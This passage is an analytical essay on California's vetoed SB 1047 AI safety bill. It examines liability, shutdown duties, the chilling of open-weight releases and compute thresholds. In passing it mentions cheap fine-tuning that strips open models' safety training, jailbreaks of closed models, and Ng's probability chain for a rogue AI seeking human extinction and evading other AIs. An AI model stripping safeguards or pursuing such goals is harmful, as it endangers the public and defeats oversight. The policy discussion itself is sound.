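The bill's supporters also argued that developers already owed the public reasonable care under civil law. Andreessen Horowitz answered that this liability is limited, because software contracts often prevent customers from suing over purely financial losses. That limit would matter little to the victims of an epidemic, who would have physical injuries and no contract with the developer. But if those victims could already sue, the bill would have created less new liability than the firm feared. It would mainly have added duties to test and prepare before anyone was hurt.

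### Defending the targets

Ng's argument leaves open how to stop attackers whom the law can't deter. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences "downstream", where attackers use what a model produces. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for instance, stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. A reader of their essay suggested better ventilation in buildings and other preparations for pandemics, which would be worthwhile even if AI never helped anyone make a virus. DNA screening can likewise catch a dangerous order whichever model the customer consulted.

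These defences protect people against models that California can't regulate, including foreign ones and open-weight models that users have already downloaded. They also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that help whatever the true level of risk.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) made this approach central to STABL, a new research organisation, in November. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they argue that society should not rely only on training models to behave well or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, "the most neglected component today".

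Kapoor and colleagues differ somewhat from Ng. They want "a broad portfolio of defenses" that includes making models safe, which leaves room for some duties on developers. If developers' precautions stopped half of all serious attacks and downstream defences stopped 80 percent of the rest, one attack in ten would succeed, compared with one in five with downstream defences alone. The real gain would probably be smaller, because an attacker skilled enough to get past the first defence is more likely to get past the second.

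Downstream defences also place a burden on people who do not profit from the models. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2024 that these defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, because any video might now be fake, everyone has to learn new ways to judge what is real. They thought developers had a moral duty to bear some of this burden but saw no legal way to make them do so.

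They are also slow to build. A developer can add a safeguard to a closed model within days, whereas a small town may take years to replace the control devices in its water system. The 2026 attacks on American water systems show what can happen in the meantime. Resilience would have been a good addition to SB 1047, and it may well be a better use of additional public money. But tests before release would still be needed, because defenders need to know what they are preparing for.

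### Whether the bill demanded a guarantee

Ng's fourth premise, that liability would drive developers away, depends on what the law would have made them liable for. In his TIME article, Ng repeatedly says that a manufacturer can't "guarantee" how people will use its product. That is true, but no version of SB 1047 required developers to give such a guarantee before releasing a model.

The March version came closest. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it let a developer make a "positive safety determination" if it could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability", including one that would appear only after outside experts modified the model. Ng attacked the term in his letter. His objection had merit because the developer of a powerful open-weight model could hardly rule out everything that experts might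 do to it.

But this determination was a way to avoid most of the bill's other duties. A developer who couldn't make the determination could still train and release the model with safeguards, as long as no unreasonable risk remained. The March text also excused honest mistakes if the developer reported them in time and stopped operating the model until it complied.

Later versions of the bill required "reasonable assurance", which was defined so as to "not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists the claim that developers had to give a guarantee among opponents' main errors, and suggests that this misunderstanding contributed to the standard's removal. The final text required only reasonable care. A court would have considered how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of its rivals, how faithfully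 the developer had followed its own, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

In TIME, Ng welcomed the removal of the perjury clause and the new dollar thresholds, but he didn't mention the new standard of care and kept arguing against a guarantee. Under the final bill, the motor manufacturer in his analogy would not have been liable just because someone put a motor in a bomb. The attorney general would have had to show that it had broken one of its duties, for example by failing to take reasonable care.

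A better version of Ng's complaint is that nobody knew what reasonable care would mean for a large AI model. Courts had no similar cases to go by, and a jury that has just heard about a disaster may find almost any precaution inadequate. Ng did write that developers found the requirements "ambiguous and confusing". Such uncertainty can discourage useful work, though much less than a law that nobody could obey.

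There is also a tension in Ng's use of the evidence. He wrote in his letter that nobody knew how to ensure a model can't be adapted to harmful uses. He noted that there was no known defence against fine-tuning that removes an open model's safety training. Closed models were vulnerable to jailbreaks, including one published by Anthropic researchers. According to Brookings, removing an open model's safeguards costs less than $2.50 and takes 45 minutes.

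Ng offered these facts as proof that developers would struggle to comply, but they are equally good evidence that releasing a capable model is risky. The chance of a catastrophe depends on whether the model could seriously help an attacker and whether someone would get past its safeguards and use it. If the safeguards do almost nothing to stop a determined attacker, the risk depends almost entirely on what the model can do.

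So Ng's own evidence makes it more important to test a model's abilities before release, which the bill required. Motor manufacturers can't prevent misuse either, but they have more than a century of experience of how much harm that misuse does, and no one has that experience with a new and more powerful model.

His evidence doesn't show that every release is too dangerous. A model that can't help much with a weapon is safe in this respect even without safeguards. If tests found a serious danger, reasonable care might mean monitoring the users of a closed model, and perhaps not publishing the weights of an open one. Ng was therefore right that complying could be impossible for a dangerous open model without giving up the release. A supporter of the bill would say that it was meant to prevent such releases.

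### Ng's own estimates

In his writing about SB 1047, Ng hardly answers the forecasts behind the bill. In TIME he dismisses the warnings as "irresponsible fear-mongering". His statement to the Senate forum, two months before Wiener introduced the bill, was much better. There he treated an AI takeover, cyberattacks and biological weapons as separate dangers, and proposed listing the steps each would require, estimating the probability of each step and multiplying those probabilities.

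Ng estimated the risk that a rogue AI would cause human extinction within 100 years by multiplying three probabilities. He put the chance that a leading system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity at less than 0.1 percent, the chance that other AI systems would fail to notice or stop it at less than 1 percent, and the chance that it would gain the means to kill everyone at less than 1 percent. Multiplied together, these give a risk of less than one in ten million. Ng said he meant the calculation to illustrate the method, though he did believe the risk was vanishingly small.

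His figure is far below even the sceptics' forecasts. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100 is 38,000 times as high, although it covered every way AI could cause extinction and his covered only one. His result also depends heavily on the probabilities in the multiplication. If the leading AI systems come from similar training, a flaw that turns one of them against people may affect the others as well. The chance that they fail to stop it could then be closer to 50 percent than to 1 percent, and using 50 percent would make the result 50 times as high.

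Ng gave no figure for the harms that mattered more to SB 1047. On biological weapons, he compared a model's advice to tips on winning an Olympic medal, which are easy to get but don't make winning much easier. Most biologists he consulted seemed to think making a weapon would remain hard even with AI. He wanted government agencies to study the steps in detail and estimate the odds, which is a reasonable ground for not giving a number himself.

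He was more confident about cyberattacks. If AI makes software weaknesses easier to find, he wrote, "the advantage lies with the defender", who can fix them. He made an exception for unequal contests, such as a foreign state attacking a regional bank. That exception now looks at least as important as his general claim, because a lone hacker broke into company websites so cheaply in 2026.

Ng also named an early warning sign, which LeCun never did. He expected AI to help rich pharmaceutical companies produce "numerous cures" quickly and cheaply before it helped a poorly funded terrorist create a dangerous organism. This is sensible, because the companies have far more money and skill. But new drugs, unlike weapons, have to go through years of clinical trials, so the warning could come too late unless observers watched the companies' laboratories rather than the medicines they sell.

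Ng thought carefully about the harm excessive regulation could do, including the medical and scientific advances it might delay, but gave much less thought to the harm of acting too late. In TIME he recommended researching "unidentified harms" first and regulating harmful applications afterwards, but he didn't say what should happen if a model with a dangerous ability was ready for release before the research was finished.

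## Whether the bill would have chilled open-source AI

Ng's omission matters most for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Opponents of SB 1047 worried instead that the bill would scare developers out of publishing even safe open-weight models.

A chilling effect occurs when people give up a lawful activity because they fear liability. In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, published in April 2024, Jeremy Howard, who runs the research lab Answer.AI, told the bill's authors that researchers would "self-censor" for fear of triggering its provisions. Lofgren warned in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats that large companies would release fewer models. An interview with Anjney Midha on the website of his firm, a16z, includes the prediction that open-source AI research in the United States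 would be "completely crushed".

Opponents who said the bill would chill open-source AI needed to show that developers would hold back even models they were allowed to publish. Releases that the bill would have banned don't count as a chilling effect. If a model would seriously help someone make a biological weapon, stopping its release was the purpose of the bill. Bengio (2024) wrote that he had supported open source all his life but did not consider it good in all circumstances.

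Li thought the shutdown requirement would chill open-source AI because people would be afraid to build on a model that someone might switch off. Li, Ng and Howard all objected that the original developer would be held responsible for what others did with its model. Ng added that compliance would cost more than groups without revenue could afford.

### Whether shutdown reached downloaded copies

Li wrote on 6 August that every model above the threshold would need a "kill switch", and that programmers would hesitate to build on downloaded programs that might be deleted. Wiener had already promised, at a town hall before the summer amendments, to limit the requirement to models in the developer's possession, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. He wrote in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* of 1 July that an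 amendment had made this limit "crystal clear". Andreessen Horowitz replied on 2 August that this was "not accurate" and that the requirement applied to all covered models "whether in the control of the developer or not".

The dispute was about three words in the definition of a full shutdown, which meant stopping the following:

| | June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training of a covered model | The same |
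| The model itself | "A covered model" | "A covered model controlled by a developer" |
| Derivatives | "All covered model derivatives controlled by a developer" | The same |

The June wording is from an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), and Andreessen Horowitz's description of the July text matches it. The firm was right that the July text required developers to be able to stop "a covered model" without limiting this to models they controlled. But the bill also counted "an unmodified copy of a covered model" as a derivative, and developers had to be able to stop only the derivatives they controlled. A set of weights on a stranger's computer is an unmodified copy. If it had also counted as "a covered model", the limit on derivatives would have had no effect on the most ordinary kind of copy.

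A court would therefore probably have read the July text as Wiener did. The committee read it that way too, writing that the open-source community could "rest easy". "Crystal clear" was still an exaggeration, but the August amendments added the missing words. Li published her article nine days before the Appropriations Committee approved those amendments. Her fear that someone would delete downloaded programs rested on a poor reading of the July text and was plainly wrong about the final one.

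Andreessen Horowitz also argued that hackers could exploit a kill switch, as they can exploit a back door in encryption. The bill didn't require a hidden off switch inside the weights, to which this would be a good objection. According to the supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, developers could choose their own method. A developer can stop a model on its own servers by stopping the programs that run it. The firm also complained that nobody could know before training whether a model would be covered, so every model would need the switch. But a company usually knows in advance if it will spend more than $100 million on computing power.

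One provision reached beyond the developer's own copies. The bill would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut off machines, including those running models, for customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model. A company running a downloaded model on that scale could have lost access to its rented machines, though not its copy of the weights. Few startups or students rent close to that much computing power.

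A shutdown order was a bigger threat to most startups if they used closed models. Andreessen Horowitz warned that businesses might "suddenly lose access" if the state ordered a developer to shut a model down. That could happen to a company that sends its requests to the developer's servers, but one with its own copy of the weights could keep using the model. The rule gave startups a small reason to prefer open models. It also left a gap in the bill's protection. Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, admitted in *Guide to SB 1047* that if an open model turned out to be dangerous, nobody could shut down every copy.

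### Who would have answered for modified copies

Responsibility for other people's modifications was a more serious problem for open developers. Ng raised it in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* (2024), a newsletter piece he wrote before the August amendments. He quoted a duty to protect "the covered model and all covered model derivatives" from misuse and unsafe modification, and asked how developers could comply when leading researchers didn't agree on how to do it.

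Ng's quotation has an ellipsis just after "derivatives". The final bill has "controlled by the developer" at that point, as does the Assembly committee's summary of the June text. Ng may have cut the words for length, but they change the meaning. They limit the duty to stopping intruders from getting into the developer's own systems and stealing or altering its models. That duty is hard to meet against a foreign intelligence service, but it doesn't require the developer to control what people do with published weights.

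Other duties lacked that limit, and Howard gave a good example of why this mattered in a June 2024 article. The developers of Qwen 2, a Chinese model, had trained it to repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Someone else then fine-tuned it for about 0.03 percent of the original training time, after which its answers described Taiwan as a sovereign state and discussed the detention of Uyghurs. Most Western readers would call that an improvement, but the same technique can remove a model's refusal to help with weapons, and 0.03 percent of a $150 million training cost is $45,000.

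Under the final text of SB 1047, a startup that fine-tuned another firm's model would have counted as a developer only if it spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Suppose a firm spent $150 million on computing power to train a model and published the weights. A startup that spent $3 million fine-tuning it would not have counted as a developer. A startup that spent $12 million would have counted only if it also met the operations threshold.

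The second startup has passed the first threshold, so the price of computing determines whether it also passes the threshold for operations. In July 2024, Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million. At that price, $12 million buys 1.2 × 10^25 operations, less than half the number required.

| Party | Position under the final text | Duties |
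|---|---|---|
| Firm that releases the $150 million model | Developer of a covered model | All of them |
| Startup that spends $3 million | Not a developer | None |
| Startup that spends $12 million at 2024 prices | Not a developer | None |
| The same startup if prices fell by more than 60 percent | Developer of a new covered model | All of them, for its own version |

Li's "budding coders and entrepreneurs" would thus have had no duties under the bill for fine-tuning on this scale. Calvin, policy counsel for one of the bill's sponsors, adds in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a startup would have counted only its own spending, so heavy fine-tuning by earlier users would not by itself have made the startup a developer.

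At 2024 prices, the releasing firm would have remained responsible for the risks that both startups' versions posed. MLex's *Controversial California AI safety bill* (2024) reported in September that Wiener had told reporters developers were not responsible if someone turned an open model into "effectively, a different model". That was true only if the change cost enough. A $45,000 fine-tune could greatly change a model's behavior without shifting any responsibility to the person who did it.

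The drafting was also careless. The final text defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. Under a literal reading, this covered a copy fine-tuned for $12 million but not one fine-tuned for $3 million, which would have excused the original developer from responsibility for the cheap modifications that worried people most. The wording was probably a mistake, because Mowshowitz and the supporters' summary both treated cheaper modifications as derivatives.

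Under SB 1047, a firm releasing a covered model would have had to explain in its safety protocol how its tests dealt with "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, however much they cost. The bill also counted critical harms that the original covered model had materially enabled.

If prices fell and the $12 million startup became a developer, it would have needed its own protocol before fine-tuning. Mowshowitz wrote that responsibility would then pass to the startup. But the bill still required the releasing firm's protocol to consider whether someone could use its model to create another dangerous covered model.

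### What the releasing firm would still have had to show

The strongest objection concerns weights that a firm has published and can't recall. Before release, the firm would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative. If there was an unreasonable risk that a derivative would enable a critical harm, the bill would have barred the firm from releasing the model. These duties extended to copies the firm did not control.

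A month before the amendments, Understanding AI wrote that Meta probably couldn't stop users from fine-tuning away its Llama models' refusals to help with cyberattacks and bombs. If Meta had to give assurances about those modified versions, it might have been able to comply only by keeping the weights private. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face added in their letter that a developer could control what people did with a general-purpose tool only by seriously invading their privacy.

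The looser standard of care adopted in August did not change this structure. In practice, the firm would have had to assume that someone would remove the safeguards. It could have fine-tuned its own model to be as dangerous as possible, then measured how much that version helped with weapons or cyberattacks. If it helped only slightly, the firm could have published the weights and kept the test results as evidence of its care.

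OpenAI later did something very similar without SB 1047 in force. Before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, though it might have added slightly to what existing open models could do in biology. OpenAI judged that it could go ahead with the release. So a developer can produce the kind of evidence the bill would have required, at least when the results are reassuring.

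Open developers whose models failed such a test, however, might have had no lawful way to publish them, because they can't monitor users and block the suspicious ones. Mowshowitz accepted this and told Understanding AI, "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped." He is right about models that clearly give an amateur serious help with a weapon. Losing those releases would be a drawback of the bill, but it would not be a chilling effect.

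The bill would have chilled open releases mainly when a model's test results were ambiguous. Understanding AI gave the example of a model that helps people attack computer systems but helps defenders even more. It was unclear whether Meta could argue in court that those benefits made the risk reasonable. Mowshowitz thought it could, because reasonable care normally involves weighing risks against benefits. But no court had applied that standard to published model weights, and company lawyers tend to assume the worst.

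An open developer also has less reason to take a legal risk. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a model is worth $20 million to the firm and $500 million to everyone who uses it, and the firm expects the extra liability to cost $30 million. The firm will not release the weights, even though the public would have gained far more than $30 million. A company that sells access to a closed model collects more of the benefit itself, so the same liability is less likely to deter it. But a firm can gain more from openness than it seems to. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2024 that releasing Meta's server, network and data-centre designs had saved the company billions.

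Only the liability that SB 1047 added should count in judging whether it would have chilled open-source AI. People harmed by a negligent developer could already sue, and the bill covered only harms that the developer's own release had materially enabled. Calvin explained that a developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have made a dangerous model from scratch.

The bill was less clear about what would happen if another dangerous open model was already available. Under the supporters' "but-for" test, a developer could have argued that the attacker would have used that model instead. However, the exception for public information did not cover information from other covered models. A developer who wanted to publish a close match to an existing Chinese model would have needed a court to reconcile these two rules.

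### Groups without revenue and universities

Ng's complaint about cost was much better founded before August. Under the July text, the Frontier Model Division could have lowered the compute threshold for fine-tuned models so far that small teams would have needed auditors and lawyers. Ng feared that companies hostile to open source would lobby for that. The division could also have charged developers fees.

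The $10 million floor for fine-tuning, added in August, would have protected small teams without revenue, because no agency could lower it. Such a team doesn't spend $10 million fine-tuning a model unless someone else pays. After the amendments, Ng's argument about compliance costs applied to almost none of the volunteers and small teams he had in mind.

The bill could still have hurt startups indirectly if it had led the largest companies to stop publishing their models, because startups often use open models when they can't afford to train their own. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* called this opponents' "ultimate fear", with Meta as the main example. The loss would have been limited to the largest models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, the most powerful open model at its release in July 2024, used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well under half the bill's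 threshold.

The same is true of Li's claim that the bill would "deal a death knell to academic AI". Students who download an open model, study it and fine-tune it cheaply would not have counted as developers under the bill, and the shutdown duty would not have applied to their copies. Marcus made the shutdown point in his reply to Li. Universities would have lost access only to models that companies decided not to publish. Losing the largest ones might have hurt their research, since some behaviour appears only in very capable models, but they could have kept working with the many models below the threshold.

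Li also argued that universities would themselves come under the bill if governments gave them enough money to train large models, though she acknowledged that no academic model was then close to the threshold. Her argument may not have applied to public universities, because a developer had to be a "person", which the bill defined as an individual, a company or "any other nongovernmental organization". Unlike a private university such as Stanford, where Li works, the University of California could have argued that it was none of these.

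The bill offered academics one possible benefit, the public computing cluster CalCompute, which the August amendments sought to place at the University of California. But the final text required only a plan for the cluster, and even that depended on funding from the legislature, so Li could reasonably have given it little weight.

### What has happened to open releases since

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can directly test the prediction that it would have chilled open-source AI. If it had become law, the best evidence of a chill would have been a developer that planned to publish a covered model, found no serious danger in its tests, and then withheld the weights because its lawyers were worried. A fall in the number of large open releases would have been weaker evidence, especially if developers outside California's jurisdiction were also publishing fewer.

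Developers have kept publishing open models since the veto. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, Meta released two Llama 4 models that April, and OpenAI later released gpt-oss. These releases don't show that the veto protected open models, because SB 1047 would probably not have covered any of them. The processor time the companies reported would have cost well under $100 million for each release.

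Companies' responses to European rules provide some evidence that regulation can affect releases. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out in its August letter that Meta and Apple had recently decided to keep some AI products out of the European Union. Apple's decision concerned a competition law, and Meta's main complaint was about privacy rules, so neither company was reacting to a duty to test for catastrophes. Meta also published its model elsewhere. These decisions show that a company may withhold a model from one market when it thinks the rules are unpredictable, but they are weaker evidence that a company would stop publishing weights altogether, which the bill's opponents predicted. However, weights are easy to copy across borders, so a firm that feared liability in California could not have avoided it by blocking downloads there.

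The EU's safety duties for the largest general-purpose models are a closer comparison. They have applied since August 2025 and start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. No developer seems to have publicly blamed either these duties or California's 2025 law for its decision to keep model weights private. The California law is a much weaker test, though, because it has no release ban like SB 1047's.

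Companies also have other reasons to keep weights private. In July 2025, when no such law was in force in California, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Alibaba, a Chinese company that has published many open models, launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 without releasing its weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). If SB 1047 had been in force, opponents would probably have blamed it for decisions like Meta's.

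If SB 1047 had become law, its critics might also have blamed it for the success of Chinese open models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, led all open-weight models on an index that combines several tests, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). American developers lost that lead even though the bill never became law. They were already struggling to keep it in June 2024, when Jeremy Howard judged two Chinese open models generally stronger than Meta's best.

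Moonshot also took a precaution available to open developers by removing material about cyberattacks from its model's training data before publishing the weights. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Training a model to refuse requests leaves its knowledge in place, and cheap fine-tuning may recover it. Undoing Moonshot's precaution should take more work, because the missing material has to be supplied.

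The precaution makes the model less useful for defending computer systems, which takes many of the same skills as attacking them. Moonshot also gave up only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, which had scored 33 percent, and still published a model that was much better at hacking. Under SB 1047, a court might have had to decide whether that was reasonable care. Moonshot could have shown that it had taken a real precaution that made its product less capable, and the attorney general could have replied that a model scoring 81 percent was still too dangerous to publish.

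## Whether training compute and cost can predict danger

A court would have considered Moonshot's hacking score only if SB 1047 covered the model, which depended on how much computing power Moonshot used to train it and what that power cost. The bill's definition of a covered model therefore rested on a forecast that models above a certain size might be capable of critical harm and that smaller ones were not worth regulating.

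Legislators had good reasons to use compute. Models trained with more of it had generally done better on tests of ability, and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a report by the research group Epoch AI, calls it "a useful proxy" for a model's capabilities. Before training starts, there is no model to test, but the developer knows roughly how much compute it will use. Many of the bill's duties applied at that stage, so the legislature needed a measure available then.

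However, compute is a guide to a model's general ability, and the bill was about a few specific dangers. The bill would have covered an enormous model that could only forecast the weather, but not a much smaller one that specialised in designing viruses.

### What makes a threshold arbitrary

Li complained that the bill set "an arbitrary threshold" based on computing power "or" a training cost of $100 million. The "or" was wrong, because a model had to meet both conditions. Any exact number is arbitrary in the sense that a slightly different one would work as well. A speed limit of 70 miles an hour is arbitrary in this sense too, but it is useful because faster driving is more dangerous.

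The complaint is more serious for harms that have little to do with a model's size, such as those Li wanted the bill to address. People can make deepfakes with small, cheap models, and a model of any size can be biased. But the evidence in 2024 suggested that larger models would be more capable of helping with weapons and cyberattacks. Li did not dispute this or propose a better measure.

Li's worry that the threshold might one day cover universities depended on governments paying for academic models of that size. Even if computing became very cheap, a university would have had to spend more than $100 million on computing power for a single model before the bill covered it. A laboratory with that budget could probably afford a safety protocol and an audit, and a thief could misuse its model as easily as a company's. Li could still have objected that the duties would use up public money meant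 for research.

### The "virtual certainty" about startups

Andreessen Horowitz expected the bill's reach to grow much faster. In its August letter, the firm cited an Epoch AI estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year, and concluded that the number of covered models would "likely at least triple within the year". It also cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years at little extra cost. The firm therefore called it "a virtual certainty" that the bill's thresholds would "soon cover a large number of startups".

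The growth rate was sound. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. At 4.1-fold growth a year, the time needed to get from a model of that size to one of 10^26 operations is

ln(10^26 / 3.8 × 10^25) / ln 4.1 ≈ 0.69 years,

or about eight months, which points to March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025.

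Past growth in training compute also supported the firm's argument. According to an earlier article by Epoch AI, only two models in 2020 were trained with more than 10^23 operations, but developers released over 40 such models in 2023. A fixed compute threshold that at first applies only to the industry's leaders can apply to dozens of models three years later.

The firm counted the wrong models. The three it named, from Google, Meta and OpenAI, exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning an existing covered model. Their developers had trained them from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26. No released model had reached it, so there was also no publicly known covered model to fine-tune. The firm should have started from zero, and tripling that figure would not have changed it.

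Ordinary fine-tuning used far less compute than the bill's threshold. The modification of Qwen 2 that Howard described took about 0.03 percent of the original training time. The same share of a 10^26 training run is 3 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the threshold. Even if the compute used for fine-tuning grew 4.1-fold a year, it would take almost five years to get there. A company could reach the threshold sooner by putting a model through a long course of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards success.

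The bigger problem with the prediction is the $100 million floor. In mid-2024, 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million, so the compute and cost tests covered much the same models. Moore's Law should make a fixed amount of computing cheaper over time, which would have brought more companies under the bill every year if it had used compute alone. With the floor, falling prices would instead have removed models of a given size from the bill's coverage, and a run of 10^26 operations would soon have cost too little to qualify.

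Suppose a startup's largest model in August 2024 took 10^24 operations and cost $1 million. If its training runs grew 4.1-fold a year, the startup would reach 10^26 operations in late 2027. But if the price of computing halved every two years, that run would cost only about $32 million, and the bill would not apply. The cost of a run would pass the bill's $100 million threshold around the end of 2028, when it would be a hundred times what the startup spent in 2024.

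The firm compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s, whose limits on "supercomputers" would apply to today's smartphones. This is a good argument against a fixed compute threshold, but the controls would not apply to smartphones if they had also exempted machines costing less than a million dollars.

Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million floor "largely meaningless" because the training costs of early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" it. As evidence, it said many had raised well over $100 million from investors to pay for training. But the floor counted only the computing power used to train one model, not data, salaries or other models. At 2024 prices, a startup that spent more than $100 million on computing power for one model would also have reached about 10^26 operations. If startups had routinely done this, some models released by then should have used about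 that many operations.

The firm had a better case on fine-tuning, where the July text had no dollar floor and falling prices would have brought smaller companies under the bill. At 2024 prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $30 million. If prices halved every two years, the cost would fall below $10 million in autumn 2027, and the $10 million floor added in August would not have mattered until then.

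### How models improved without growing

In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that around 30 notable models would have been trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. For 2027, it projected about 10 in its slower scenario and about 80 in its faster one. The projections count each large training run once, so a company's later versions of the same underlying model do not add to the total.

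The projections count models regardless of cost, so they support Andreessen Horowitz less than they seem to. Epoch itself did warn that the threshold could become difficult to operate after a few years. But if the price of computing halves every two years, a run of 10^26 operations costs $50 million in 2026 and $12.5 million in 2030, and SB 1047 would have covered only models that used considerably more computing than that.

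xAI was less than two years old when it released Grok-3, so in that sense the first company known to have passed 10^26 was a startup. The firm could have cited this example, but a company that can afford one of the largest training runs in the world has little in common with the small businesses the firm said it was worried about.

Later figures from Anthropic are harder to reconcile with the firm's prediction. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous backslashN (2026) notes that Anthropic's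 Sam McCandlish has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

Anthropic could have afforded bigger training runs. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even at 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost about 1 percent of that. Much of the rest presumably went to serving customers and running experiments.

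Anthropic could build better models without larger training runs because developers keep finding network designs, data and training procedures that let a model learn as much from fewer operations. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency and multiply it by the number of operations to get "effective compute". If efficiency triples, 10^26 operations achieve what previously took 3 × 10^26. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 produced a gain of about that size. According to Kaplan, algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in AI capabilities in recent years.

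The table starts with a capability that took 10^26 operations and $100 million to produce in 2024. The illustrative assumptions are that efficiency triples every year and the price of computing halves every two years.

| Year | Operations needed for the same capability | Cost of producing it | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10^26 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $5.6 million | $50 million |
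| 2028 | 1.2 × 10^24 | $0.3 million | $25 million |

Kaplan's disclosure weakens the prediction that the bill would soon cover many startups. If a company with Anthropic's budget can advance the frontier with models below 10^26, a startup can build a useful product without coming close to the threshold. Anthropic's figures don't show how many larger models other companies have trained. But if outsiders have also overestimated other developers' compute, fewer models exceed the threshold than they think.

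Because of efficiency gains, size was also a worse guide to danger than the bill's supporters had hoped. SB 1047 would probably have covered Grok-3 in early 2025, but it would not have covered some of the more capable Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026. Newsom's veto message warned about smaller models, and he was right that a threshold based on size could miss important ones.

Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and when developers use the same methods, a larger training run usually produces a more capable model. But a fixed number of operations is a poor way to compare models built in different years.

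### Whether a first filter is enough

The bill's defenders could reply that the threshold was only a first filter, since developers could still release covered models that passed their tests. This is a fairly good answer to Li. If the threshold covered a harmless model, the tests would correct the mistake, though the developer would still have the burden of testing, some paperwork and an audit. But the bill had no later step to catch a dangerous model that the threshold missed, because the developer would have had no duty to test it.

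They could also reply that the state could revise the threshold. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have kept the original 10^26 threshold in force until the Government Operations Agency replaced it. Andreessen Horowitz had objected that the July version of this power gave the Frontier Model Division "far too much unchecked discretion". The firm also complained that the thresholds would go out of date. The two complaints are compatible, since officials could have lowered the thresholds as well as raised them, but a threshold that nobody could revise would have gone out of date sooner.

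It is unclear whether the agency should have raised or lowered the threshold. The growing number of large models was a reason to raise it, as Epoch AI suggested, but efficiency gains were a reason to lower it, because a capability that is dangerous when it takes 10^26 operations is just as dangerous when it takes 10^25.

One compromise would cover only models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run. Epoch's median projection is that 11 models would meet this threshold in 2030. The rule would exempt nearly all startups, but it would also release developers from their duties once they could build a dangerous capability with less compute than the threshold. This might be acceptable if defenders had used the intervening years to prepare, for example by fixing the weaknesses that the first models with that capability had found.

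The agency could not have solved the problem by lowering the compute threshold alone, because the $100 million floor was in the statute and only the legislature could have changed it. A model trained with less than 10^26 operations in 2026 probably cost less than $100 million, so the bill would not have covered it at any compute threshold. The floor would have kept falling prices from bringing startups under the bill, but it would also have prevented the agency from extending coverage as training became more efficient.

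SB 53, the narrower law that California adopted in 2025, also makes some duties depend on the developer's revenue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that amendments raised the revenue threshold for a "large frontier developer" from $100 million to $500 million. Revenue distinguishes startups from large companies better than the cost of one training run does. But the amendments also excluded models below the law's compute threshold, so a rich company's most efficient models could still fall outside the law.

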